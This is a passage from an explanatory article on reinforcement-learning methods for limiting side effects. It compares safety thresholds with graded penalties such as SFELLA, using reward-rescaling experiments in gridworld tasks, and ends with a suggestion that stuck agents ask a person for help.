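A designer rarely knows how to scale the task reward relative to the safety reward, so Smith and colleagues multiplied each one separately by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. They expected SFELLA to handle these changes better than the threshold, but judged the support for this mixed. When they rescaled the task reward, SFELLA did significantly better during learning in ten of the sixteen cases and worse in five. When they rescaled the safety reward, it did better in six cases and worse in two, according to their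 results table.

Rescaling the task reward made almost no difference to the thresholded agent, because the agent uses that reward only to break ties. SFELLA is similarly insensitive to rescaling if the task rewards are large, because of its logarithm. Multiplying the task rewards by a hundred raises the gain from leaving the doors open only from 0.044 to 0.045.

Rescaling the safety reward was more dangerous. When Smith and colleagues divided it by ten without changing the threshold, the damage from an open door fell within the limit. The thresholded agent then left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner. SFELLA still closed the doors, because leaving them open would have lost it 0.11 and gained it only 0.04, but it failed on Sokoban and did poorly with breakable bottles. Dividing the safety reward by a hundred made SFELLA leave the doors open too.

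#### What a gain can buy

Under SFELLA, a large enough task reward can outweigh any amount of damage, but the reward required rises very steeply. Compared with an option worth zero on both objectives, damage of 1 is worth accepting for a task reward of about 5 points. Damage of 2 requires 594 points, and damage of 3 about 190 million. If the task reward can't exceed 50 points, no damage above 1.6 is worth accepting, so a bounded goal again turns a graded penalty into a limit.

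Sometimes the designer wants a large gain to justify a small loss. In a separate experiment, an agent had to balance its supplies of food, drink and gold. When gold yielded 16 times as much per step as food, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for an agent with an older curve that levels off for gains. The SFELLA agent ended with much more gold and slightly less food and drink. A strict threshold on food and drink would have ruled out even a slight shortfall.

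In the bottle tests, the agents applied these curves to expected values, so SFELLA subtracts 1.72 both for a 1 per cent chance of 100 units of damage and for a certain 1 unit. Applying the curve to each outcome before averaging would subtract about 10⁴¹ for the gamble. A threshold can also apply to either the average or each outcome. If it applies to the average, an agent can stay within the limit while running a small risk of disaster. Ding and colleagues recommend averaging first when the designer cares about results over many runs, and scoring each outcome first when every run matters, as it does for a patient choosing a treatment.

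### Choosing between them

The evidence on side effects comes mostly from tasks with a few dozen states and damage that is easy to measure. Space Traders has only two decisions. Researchers have also applied thresholded methods to larger problems. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapts them to neural networks for driving in traffic, and Tercan and Prabhu report that it replaced fixed thresholds with an allowance relative to the best achievable value. A designer using that version might ask for a trip at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest one, instead of a trip within 30 minutes. In June 2024, Federation University announced new funding for Vamplew and Foale to continue their work on multi-objective learning for AI safety (*Improving the safety of advanced AI systems*).

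A threshold works well when the designer can state the limit in advance and no benefit should override it. The designer doesn't have to judge how much damage a task is worth. But the agent needs accurate estimates of damage near the limit and a safe way to keep working. It also has no reason to reduce damage that is already within the limit.

A graded cost gives the agent a reason to keep reducing side effects, and it is easier to learn from because every reduction in damage counts. But its weight determines how much damage the agent will accept for a given gain on its goal, so a designer who sets the weight too low unintentionally permits harmful trades. Bounding the goal's utility rules out the worst of them. If the agent can always do nothing without penalty, a bounded goal with a steep linear penalty is probably the best starting point, since it combines a firm limit with a reason to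 stay well below it. When the designer wants an intermediate plan, as in Space Traders, a single penalty weight may cause the agent to skip that plan, so an explicit threshold works better.

An agent with a threshold also needs a fallback for when it gets stuck. Smith and colleagues suggest it should ask a person for help if its safety rule blocks an action it would have chosen using a plain sum and it has no other usable plan. The agent holding two bottles would meet both conditions, and the person could take one of the bottles.
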